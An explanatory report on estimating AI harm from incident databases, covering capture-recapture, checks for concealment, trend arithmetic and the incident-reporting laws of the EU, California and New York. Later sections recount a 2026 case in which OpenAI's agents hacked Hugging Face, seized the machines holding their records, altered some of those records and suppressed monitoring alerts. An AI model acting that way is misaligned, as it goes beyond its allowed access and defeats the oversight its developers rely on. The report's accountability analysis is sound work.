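*Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (Banks, Couzens and Planty, 2015) used capture-recapture to estimate how many people US police killed in eight of the years from 2003 to 2011. The Bureau of Justice Statistics listed 3,620 deaths and the FBI listed 3,385, with 1,681 on both lists. Multiplying the two list sizes and dividing by the overlap gives about 7,290. A more detailed version of the method gave 7,427. By that estimate, each list held about half the deaths, and 28% were on neither.

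The researchers knew that the lists were not independent, because some states had used the same reporting channels for both. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) adds that 26 states had relied entirely on public media to find deaths for the Bureau's list. A killing that made the news was therefore probably more likely to be on both lists, which would make the estimate too low. To correct for this, Lum and Ball measured how strongly lists of killings depended on each other in five countries with at least three lists each, including Colombia and Kosovo. Applying those values to the American lists gave a total of about 10,000.

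Banks and colleagues also published an upper estimate of 9,937, which allows for police agencies that sent in nothing. Lum and Ball's high figure allows for a different problem, lists that shared sources, so the two figures don't confirm each other. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Correction*, a note on their own study of such deaths, that Lum and Ball did not adjust for nonreporting agencies. Adjusting for both problems would presumably give a total above 10,000.

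#### Reporting a range

Lum and Ball express the dependence between two lists as an odds ratio. It compares the odds of being on the second list for incidents that are on the first with the odds for incidents that are not. A ratio of 1 means the lists are independent. For the lists of 60 and 50 that share 20, the number of incidents on neither list is 60 times the odds ratio:

| Odds ratio | Incidents on neither list | Estimated total |
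|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the lists avoid each other's cases) | 30 | 120 |
| 1 (independent) | 60 | 150 |
| 3 | 180 | 270 |
| 10 | 600 | 690 |

In the example with 200 hidden incidents, the true odds ratio is 11, but nobody could calculate it from the two lists. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence, but they must still make an assumption about the cases missing from every list. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) proposes letting the dependence vary up to a stated limit and reporting the resulting range of estimates.

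Better statistics can't remove the need for the assumption. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain that different assumptions can fit the same lists equally well and produce arbitrarily different totals. They advise researchers who can't justify any of the assumptions for their data to publish no estimate. That is the right advice for anyone trying to estimate all harm from AI with only the AIID and AIM. Somebody who could match the AIID with an insurer's confidential claims would have a better case for publishing a range, because many of those claims never reach a journalist.

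### Did somebody leave cases out on purpose?

A gap can result from carelessness, a technical fault or a wish to hide something. To tell these apart, the auditor looks for cases that differ only in how much someone had to lose by reporting them.

Poblete-Cazenave's study gives an example from the nearly 150 US counties where the sheriff is also the coroner. In these counties, the person who commands the officers involved in a killing also certifies how the victim died. When Poblete-Cazenave compared police killings close to a county border, those on the sheriff-coroner side were 15 to 19 percentage points less likely to be in the FBI's file. Where counties switched to the sheriff-coroner system, this gap appeared only after the switch, though few counties switched. The raw figures don't show the gap. Sheriff-coroner counties reported 45% of police killings to the FBI, compared with 35% in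 counties where law enforcement can't certify deaths, but the two groups of counties differ in many other ways.

*Strategic Bureaucratic Opacity* (2023) also compared neighbouring counties, and found 46% more underreported killings where law enforcement can certify the cause of death. The two studies disagree about how the killings were concealed. The 2023 paper concludes that the missing deaths were most often recorded as homicides in undetermined circumstances, whereas Poblete-Cazenave finds that agencies mostly didn't report them at all.

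An auditor could look for a similar border in AI. For example, a developer might run a chatbot itself and also license it to other companies. If independent reviewers judged 100 complaints from each side to be equally serious, but the licensees had reported 30 of theirs as incidents and the developer only 10, the product could not explain the difference. The difference could still come from different staff or reporting rules.

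Some simpler tests need less data:

| What to examine | Suspicious pattern | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases near a reporting threshold | Many just below it and few just above | People round their estimates |
| Late reports | Serious cases arrive late and minor ones on time | Serious cases take longer to investigate |
| Missing fields | Blanks are most common where the software may have been at fault | The company is protecting trade secrets, or the crash destroyed the data |
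| Who discovered the case | Outsiders find most of the serious cases and the company finds the mild ones | Serious cases attract outsiders |

The threshold test usually requires a company's internal records, because cases below the threshold don't appear in the public data. An auditor with those records could test NHTSA's $1,000 threshold for minor driverless-car crashes, which took effect in June 2025, by comparing the company's damage estimates before and after that month. If estimates of $900 to $1,000 suddenly became common while repair bills stayed the same, the threshold would probably be influencing the company's estimates.

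#### Tesla's late reports

In 2025 NHTSA began to investigate why Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. According to the agency, Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had since fixed (Claims Journal, 2025).

NHTSA's (2025) October audit letter to Tesla lists more than 100 of these reports and shows what an investigator needs to test such an explanation. NHTSA asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash, because the reporting deadline runs from that date. It asked for a list of every system outage that could have affected reporting, and for the meaning of vague sources such as "Internal Data Process Review". It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash covered by The Independent, in which four people died. NHTSA found this gap without Tesla's systems, by starting from outside evidence and checking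 whether the crash was in the dataset.

Many of the report numbers in the letter are consecutive, as they would be if Tesla had filed them in batches. Tesla could have done so because it repaired a fault and then cleared the backlog, or because it caught up only once it expected questions. A better test is to compare the late reports with those that arrived on time. An ordinary outage should delay minor and serious crashes alike, so a backlog made up mainly of serious crashes would need another explanation.

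Crashes can also be missing from the data for technical reasons, without any motive to hide them. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, and that this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. The worst crashes could then be missing even if everyone at the company wanted to report them. An auditor can test for this by checking how Tesla learned of each fatal crash. If it learned of most of them from police, relatives or the press, its automatic data is not a reliable count of deaths.

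The senators, who want stricter reporting rules, also write that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes. They cite a blog post for this, but anyone can check the claim by counting each company's redacted fields in the public file.

An auditor with the car data could check whether Tesla leaves out crashes it must report to NHTSA. In its own safety statistics, Tesla counts a crash against its Full Self-Driving software only if the software was on within the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The auditor could list the crashes in which the driver took over between five and 30 seconds before impact, then look for them in NHTSA's data. If hardly any were there, Tesla might be applying its five-second rule to the reports it must file by law.

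#### Who found the case?

Comparing a company's own discoveries with those of outsiders can reveal selective reporting, but different people also look for different things. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 179 of the 202 records of real attacks or accidents involved actual harm, compared with five of the other 285, which come from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. This difference can arise without anyone hiding incidents, because researchers usually report a flaw before anyone exploits it. An auditor should therefore compare reports of the same kind, such as a company's and journalists' reports of accidents involving the same product.

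Before accusing anyone, the auditor should also check whether the reporting rules changed during the period, as NHTSA's crash-reporting rules did.

### How many missing cases would change the answer?

Some incidents will remain undiscovered after all these checks, but the auditor can calculate how many it would take to overturn a particular conclusion.

Suppose two chatbots have the same number of users, and a database lists 10 serious incidents for the first and 30 for the second. The first looks safer, but it isn't if the database is missing at least 20 more of its incidents than of the second's. If the database had 90% of the second chatbot's incidents, it would have to have 30% or fewer of the first's. A gap that large is quite plausible if, for example, the second company publishes its complaints and the first makes users sign confidentiality agreements. But Waymo would have to have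 hidden about 841 injury crashes for its true count to match the human benchmark, which is very hard to believe.

The same arithmetic can show that a finding applies only to the collection it came from. Kumar and colleagues' registry has 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, and 81 of them (24%) involved actual harm. Adding 174 unrecorded harmful incidents would raise the share to half. Many thousands of companies use AI agents, so 174 is not a large number. The researchers say that their percentages describe the registry and not the risk of using an agent.

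Bounds can account for doubtful entries as well as missing ones. Actual harm occurred in 33% of a wider group of 380 records that also includes physical systems such as driverless cars. The researchers marked 113 records in the registry as debatable because it was unclear whether the agent had acted or been the target. Deciding all the debatable cases one way lowered the share to 27%, and deciding them the other way raised it to 42%. If a reader would draw the same conclusion at either figure, the debatable cases don't affect it.

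To test how much one source could affect the result, they also removed the website that contributed the most, which raised the 24% to 31%. Removing the ten largest contributors raised it to 40%. For the AIID, the obvious version of this test is to remove the entries that Atherton submitted and see which trends remain.

Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of harms in a public database as a minimum for the true total. This is correct only after someone has checked the entries and removed duplicates, like the ones AIM held on chatbots and self-harm.

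### What a hash can and cannot prove

All of these checks rely on the records being unaltered. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, can help establish that. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash.

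A company could use hashes without publishing its records:

1. On the day it writes an incident report, it calculates the report's hash.
2. It sends the hash to a regulator or publishes it, and keeps the report private.
3. Years later, an auditor gets the report, calculates the hash again and compares the two.

If the hashes match, the report has not changed since the company hashed it, but it could still have been false from the beginning. Cruise's first written account of its San Francisco crash did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and a hash check would not have revealed the omission.

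A hash can only reveal changes made after it is taken. OpenAI copied its agents' message board after the agents had gained control of the computers that held it, so a hash taken then could not have shown whether they had already altered the original.

Separate hashes also don't reveal a missing report. To expose deletions, the company can include the previous report's hash in each new report before hashing it. This links the reports in a chain, and removing or inserting a report breaks the chain. The company could still rebuild the chain after a deletion, so an outsider has to hold a recent hash from the original to detect the change. The chain also can't reveal incidents that the company never recorded.

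For those, the auditor needs logs that were recorded automatically, before anyone decided whether the event was an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and the companies using their agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. The logs can include what the user asked, the agent's written reasoning and its browsing history. An auditor could check a random sample of logged conversations for unreported harm, as the hospital reviewers did with patients' records. Because the logs contain private information, the company should decide in advance how long to keep them and who may read them. Otherwise it can delete them after an incident and cite privacy as the reason.

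Public databases can preserve their history more simply. The AIID has offered weekly copies of its data, so anyone with an old copy can check which entries have since changed or disappeared. Kumar and colleagues never reuse a record's number, and they keep a list of which candidates they merged. Mengesha and colleagues found that AIM users can download only 100 results at a time, which makes that database harder to check. When AIM's total fell by several hundred in September 2026, an outsider would have had trouble identifying the missing entries.

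### Checks for readers who have only the published dataset

A reader without access to logs or court files can still do much of this in a day or two:

1. Save a dated copy, and compare it with an older one if you can find it. Look up any entries that have vanished.
2. Read the rules for what counts as an incident, and note when they last changed.
3. Use a random-number generator to pick 30 entries, and follow each to its earliest source. Even if all 30 are right, up to 9.5% of the dataset could be wrong.
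4. Read every entry about the dataset's funders and their main competitors, or a random 30 if there are too many.
5. Find ten incidents in a court database, a regulator's file or a local newspaper, preferably in another language, and search for them in the dataset.
6. Count the blank and redacted fields for each company.
7. Remove the largest contributor or news source, and see whether the pattern you care about is still there.
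8. Work out how many missing incidents would reverse your conclusion. If the number is small compared with what step 5 suggests is missing, don't rely on the conclusion.

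## Can incident counts show whether AI is becoming safer?

The number of recorded incidents can rise from one year to the next even while AI becomes safer. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, presents these figures under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm" and takes them as a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment. That may be true, but a 55% rise in recorded incidents can't establish it.

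### Three ways to double a count

Three quantities multiply to give the number of incidents on record:

recorded incidents = reporting rate × harm rate × exposure

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, one in 10,000 does harm, and a database picks up 10% of the harmful ones. It records 100 incidents. The next year it records 200, which could happen in any of these ways:

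| What changed | Conversations | Harmful conversations | Share recorded | Incidents on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Twice the use | 20 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Twice the danger | 10 million | 2 in 10,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Twice the reporting | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Four times the use, half the danger | 40 million | 1 in 20,000 | 10% | 200 |

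In the last row, each conversation has become half as dangerous, but the chatbot does twice as much harm in total.

The same arithmetic applies to the AIID. If its reporting rate stayed the same and people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, the harm rate fell by 22%. If neither use nor reporting changed, the harm rate rose by 55%. If use and the harm rate both stayed the same, the database recorded a larger share of incidents.

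The AI Incident Database (AIID) has grown faster. According to Atherton, it issued 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025 and 148 between May and July 2026. By mid-November, the numbers on its home page had reached 1828, another 210. Some of the 148 incidents came from Atherton's search of the Kosovo press. At least 37 of the 148 date from 2025 and at least four from 2024, so the totals for both years are still growing.

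Stanford HAI points out that the OECD's monitor, AIM, also shows a sharp increase. But AIM and the AIID both rely on the news, so more press interest in AI would raise both counts. Stanford HAI's chapter also includes a survey of businesses, which doesn't depend on journalists. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

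### What should the harm be divided by?

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. He advises a project working on it, so he has some reason to stress its importance, but his examples are persuasive. Exposure is easy to measure for driverless cars because companies such as Waymo publish their mileage. For hiring software, he cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems. That figure doesn't show how many hiring decisions AI influenced, and no regulator collects that number.

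Hospitals keep better records, but someone still has to choose what to divide the number of harmed patients by. Suppose AI contributes to harm in ten patients. The hospital could divide by the 100,000 outputs its software produced, the 5,000 decisions in which a doctor responded to one, or the 1,000 patient visits in which AI played any part. The harm rate would be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 500 or 1 in 100. The choice can also create a false trend. If an update doubles the software's outputs and the same number of patients are harmed, harm per output will halve.

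Even with a good measure of exposure, the trend can be unclear when there are few incidents. Abraham and colleagues divided the AIID's driverless-car incidents by the miles such cars drove in California. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly count was nearly flat, while incidents per million miles declined. The researchers take this as a sign that the incidents resulted from growing use rather than growing danger. But if the rate had no real trend, one at least as strong as they found would still appear by chance about 27% of the time (p = 0.274).

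AI as a whole has no common unit of measurement, because miles driven, job applications and fake videos can't be added together. The question of whether AI is becoming safer therefore has to be broken into narrower ones.

### A method that allows for no answer

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to ask the narrower questions. An analyst first writes a question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

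1. Read the figure from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. Combine several partial sources into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Incident databases usually enter at the second tier, where they supply a minimum for the harm. Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates. The result itself is one of four trajectories:

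| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

"Mitigating" does not mean that total harm is falling, because exposure may be growing faster than the harm rate is shrinking.

The option to abstain proved useful when the researchers tried to find out whether AI-enabled cyberattacks were causing more data breaches at large financial firms. Verizon's yearly figures showed breaches at such firms falling from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches were recorded without the firm's size, and nobody records failed attacks. The researchers declined to classify the trend, though an analyst who wanted a particular answer could have chosen whichever pair of figures supported it.

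### Four million bad answers

The method's main test is the question about chatbots and self-harm, for which AIM and the AIID held only a handful of individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated how many conversations with US users about suicide or self-harm the chatbots had mishandled, in three steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users (140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025), assumed that 18% were American, and scaled the result up to include rival chatbots. This gave about 34 million US users a week at the start and 243 million at the end.
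2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which makes about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The failure rate therefore fell from 60% to about 33% while the total number of failures rose by two-thirds, so the trajectory is "mitigating".

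All of the improvement came in the last five months of 2025. Under the researchers' assumptions, failures fell from roughly 150,000 a week in July to about 29,000 in December. Total harm fell by about four-fifths between those two months, even though it rose between the two years being compared. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect changes within a period.

#### What the 58.6% rests on

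The researchers give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. To get these weights, they judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random sets of values from those ranges, and their formula classified about 82% of the sets as mitigating and 14% as escalating. They count only the difference between those shares, about 69%, as classifiable, and divide it between "mitigating" and "escalating" in the same proportion as the original shares.

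The error factors are rough guesses, as the paper says. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure rate. As a result, about a tenth of the draws have more failed conversations than total conversations in 2024. The 58.6% is a way to express doubt about whether chatbots improved, not a measured probability that they did.

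#### Where the inputs came from

Both the 0.15% and the failure rates come from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published by OpenAI, which faces lawsuits over how ChatGPT treats users in distress. The researchers applied these figures to every chatbot in the United States. They also applied the 0.15%, which dates from October 2025, to the previous 21 months.

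An error in the 0.15% figure would change the number of failures and the number of conversations by the same proportion, so the failure rate would stay the same. The apparent improvement in safety therefore depends on how accurately OpenAI assessed its models' answers.

OpenAI reports that the August version of GPT-5 behaved as desired in 77% of its test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the October version in 91%. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the estimate of 4 million failures is probably too high. OpenAI also decided what counted as a good answer and used software to grade the answers in this test.

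Its other measurements also show that the models improved, but by less than the researchers' figures do. Clinicians who rated 630 answers found 52% fewer bad ones from the October model than from GPT-4o, an earlier model, while the researchers' figure fell by 87%, from 60% to 8%. In two further self-harm tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11% between August and October. Both are reductions of a little under half, whereas the researchers' figures for the same two versions show a 60% reduction.

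The later failure rate could also be too low if the grading software missed bad answers. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that harmful content sometimes got past its safeguards, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe it was. A similar mistake in the grading would make the models look safer than they were.

The data also has a gap for rival chatbots, which had about 40% of the traffic by the end of 2025. As of May 2026, Google had not released comparable figures for Gemini, the largest rival. The researchers assumed that all the rival chatbots improved exactly when ChatGPT did.

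The table recalculates the result with the paper's formula and error factors, changing only the failure rate from August 2025 onwards:

| Assumption | Failure rate in 2025 | Failures in 2025 | Weight on "mitigating" | Weight on "unclassifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 33% | 4.0 million | 59% | 32% |
| All chatbots improved by the clinicians' 52% | 43% | 5.1 million | 32% | 57% |
| ChatGPT improved as published, rivals not at all | 44% | 5.3 million | 29% | 59% |
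| ChatGPT improved by 52%, rivals not at all | 50% | 6.0 million | 16% | 75% |
| No chatbot improved | 60% | 7.2 million | 0% | 100% |

Either of the two middle assumptions alone makes "unclassifiable" the most likely result. None of the assumptions makes chatbots more dangerous per conversation, so the evidence still leans towards improvement. But calling the trend "mitigating" requires trusting one company's tests and assuming that its competitors kept pace. The rise in total failures is more certain. Conversations tripled, so the yearly total would have dropped only if the 2025 failure rate had fallen below 20%.

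### Does a constant bias cancel out?

Trends in incident counts reliably track harm only if the database records the same share of incidents each year. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than totals because stable biases cancel out. For example, if a database records 1% of incidents in both years and its count rises by half, harm has also risen by half. But if a new law raises the share recorded from 5% to 20% while harm falls from 1,000 incidents to 500, the count doubles from 50 to 100.

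Rule changes can also lower the reporting rate, as happened during one of the researchers' case studies. They found 537 reports of driverless-car crashes to the federal regulator, NHTSA, in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and they gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. But NHTSA's looser reporting rules took effect in June 2025, and the paper cites the 2023 version. The new rules would have had to remove about 740 reports to explain the whole improvement, which is hard to believe, but they could explain part of it.

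Lawsuits change reporting too, as they did for the acne drug isotretinoin. The number of individual self-harm cases in the AIID rose from two in 2024 to six in 2025, while the researchers' estimate of chatbot failures rose only 1.7-fold. If both figures are right, a failure was about 1.8 times as likely to be recorded in 2025 as in 2024. Eight cases are too few to prove that recording became more likely, but families were suing chatbot companies during this period, and a lawsuit gives reporters a document to write about.

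Official statistics can jump when an agency starts asking about AI. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first with a section on AI, and about 4,400 investment fraud complaints mentioned AI. A chart showing none for 2024 and 4,400 for 2025 would mostly reflect the addition of that section.

Press attention is harder to correct for because it can be both a cause and an effect of incident counts. Abraham and colleagues report that an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Such coverage may prompt more people to report deepfakes. The researchers tried to correct for this using the number of Google searches for "deepfake". They also adjusted for exposure, using the number of stars programmers had given deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the adjusted data,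 the jump in deepfake incidents came in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. But people also search for deepfakes when deepfakes are doing more harm, so the adjustment may remove some of the trend it is meant to reveal. Stars are also a weak measure of exposure because they don't measure how many fake videos people make with the software.

The total number of recorded incidents can mislead even if the reporting rate for every kind of harm stays the same. Suppose a database records 90% of harmful car crashes and 1% of harmful chatbot conversations. In the first year there are 100 of these crashes and 1,000 of these conversations, so it records 90 + 10 = 100 incidents. In the second year there are 50 crashes and 3,000 conversations, so it records 45 + 30 = 75. Recorded incidents fall by 25%, while the actual number of harmful events rises from 1,100 to 3,050.

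## What must be reported by law, and who can check the reports?

A new reporting law can raise an incident count even if the amount of harm stays the same, so anyone who uses the counts needs to know what the law requires. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law requiring AI developers to report certain incidents to a public authority. Under all three, the developer is usually the first to decide whether an event qualifies, and the public will see little of what is reported.

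California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, set out in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley.

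The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring or credit checks. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk".

| | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, general-purpose models (Article 55) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
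| Who must report | The system's provider | The model's provider | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, violated fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Certain injuries and deaths, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer by a model | Same as California |
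| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows or has reason to believe |
| Who receives it | National market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What becomes public | No automatic publication | No automatic publication | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 |
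| Maximum penalty | Set by member states | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who must verify it | The provider investigates, and the authority must act within seven days | Nobody independent | Nobody, though the office must "review" it | Nobody, though the office must "review" it |
| In force | High-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

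Both states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The deadlines for general-purpose models come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide to the official reporting form. According to the guide, companies must also send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Article 55 itself requires them only to report "without undue delay". The timetable is in the Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way to show that they comply.

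The penalties differ more than the reporting duties do. Both states require every frontier developer to report, but they fine only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller developer that hid a fatal incident would break the law but could not be fined under it. For a larger developer, a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. The US rules on reporting driverless-car crashes allow penalties of up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, and the EU could fine a general-purpose AI provider with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million.

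Both states also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. California added that exception late. A State Assembly analysis lists it among the changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### Which EU duties have started?

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment called the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

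Whether Article 73 itself was postponed is less clear. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, describes the postponement as covering the duties in Chapter III of the act. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the duty to report may have begun on schedule. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and few companies are likely to report anything under it while most of the rules for those systems are postponed.

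The guidance is late too. The act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still inviting comments on a draft that November. In the draft, a malfunction can be a misclassification, a sharp drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A company has to report a malfunction only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

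Even when the EU AI Act's *Article 73* is fully working, its reports won't cover all harm from high-risk AI. For AI medical devices, it requires reports only of fundamental rights violations, because separate medical device rules cover injuries. A count of deaths based on Article 73 reports would therefore miss patients killed by these devices.

### The company decides first

Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of a "serious incident", but an event is a serious incident only if the system directly or indirectly led to the harm. A provider that sees no link can conclude, perhaps sincerely, that it has nothing to report. Driverless-car companies in the United States, by contrast, must report a crash whether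 or not they think their software caused it.

A death is treated a little more strictly. The provider must then report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, while New York also requires one when the company reasonably believes one has. Suppose a developer's logs show on 1 March that a model has probably been deceiving the people who monitor it, and an internal review confirms this on 20 March. The report would be due in New York by about 4 March, but the developer could argue that it had until 4 April in California.

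Neither deadline helps if the developer doesn't know about the incident, as OpenAI says it didn't until Hugging Face got in touch.

Some of the definitions also require a prediction. Both state laws count a model's deception as an incident if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Two competent safety teams could read the same logs and disagree about whether such an event had become more likely, and the team that decides works for the company that would have to file the report.

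### Did the Hugging Face attack count?

The attack took place in July 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for six months. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported his answer in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

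SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk leads to harm | No, the damage was nowhere near that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
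| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, showing a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Arguable |

The fourth kind excludes tests designed to produce such deception. That exclusion probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure whether agents could exploit software flaws. The agents altered parts of their own records, and California says that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. But METR's investigators found little deception of humans. That was one of their less reliable findings. Someone would also have to show that the behaviour made a catastrophe more likely.

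Snow's answer is therefore defensible, but the law didn't require him to reach it. He answered 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports on the attack. His office hadn't changed its position by September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

OpenAI described the attack as a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organisation GovAI. The EU's reporting form has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days even if nobody is hurt. That would explain why the attack was reportable under EU rules but not under California's law, which was written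 with local companies in mind.

New York's law would probably not have changed the result, even if it had been in force. It defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California's law, so its shorter deadline would have applied to the same short list of events.

Under SB 53, a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury or also fits one of the other three kinds of incident. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report any of the 80 or so losses of control it admitted to California's investigators. According to the California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some of the bill's categories late in the process to incidents that result in harm. This removed many of the near misses that engineers would most like to learn from.

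California relied on older, more general laws when it sued OpenAI in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the claims as public nuisance and unfair competition.

OpenAI now wants a broader law that would require monitoring of models during training and testing for "potential serious incidents", according to a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI deserves some credit for proposing it. But it leaves out what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems, which Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought was probably the more important part. OpenAI proposed stronger security against that kind of behaviour, but in the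 quoted passages it didn't ask for a duty to report it.

### What can officials check?

SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to attach logs. If the developer later learns that the report was wrong or incomplete, it "may" file an amended one. New York's law uses the same wording.

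In the Cruise case, the regulator could see what the written report left out because it also had the video. An official who receives a four-part statement under SB 53 has nothing to compare it with. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports, but doesn't give it the power to inspect a company's systems or question its staff.

Anyone can report an incident through the office's website, so a report from the public could contradict what the developer reports. Hugging Face, for example, could have sent in its own account. If a victim filed a report and the developer didn't, officials would have a reason to ask why. But the law allows the office to review reports from the public without requiring it to.

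Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as an approach in which companies disclose evidence and government bodies have the power to verify it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law offers no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports ARI on this point. *Trust but Verify* itself says that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. (One of its 13 authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.)

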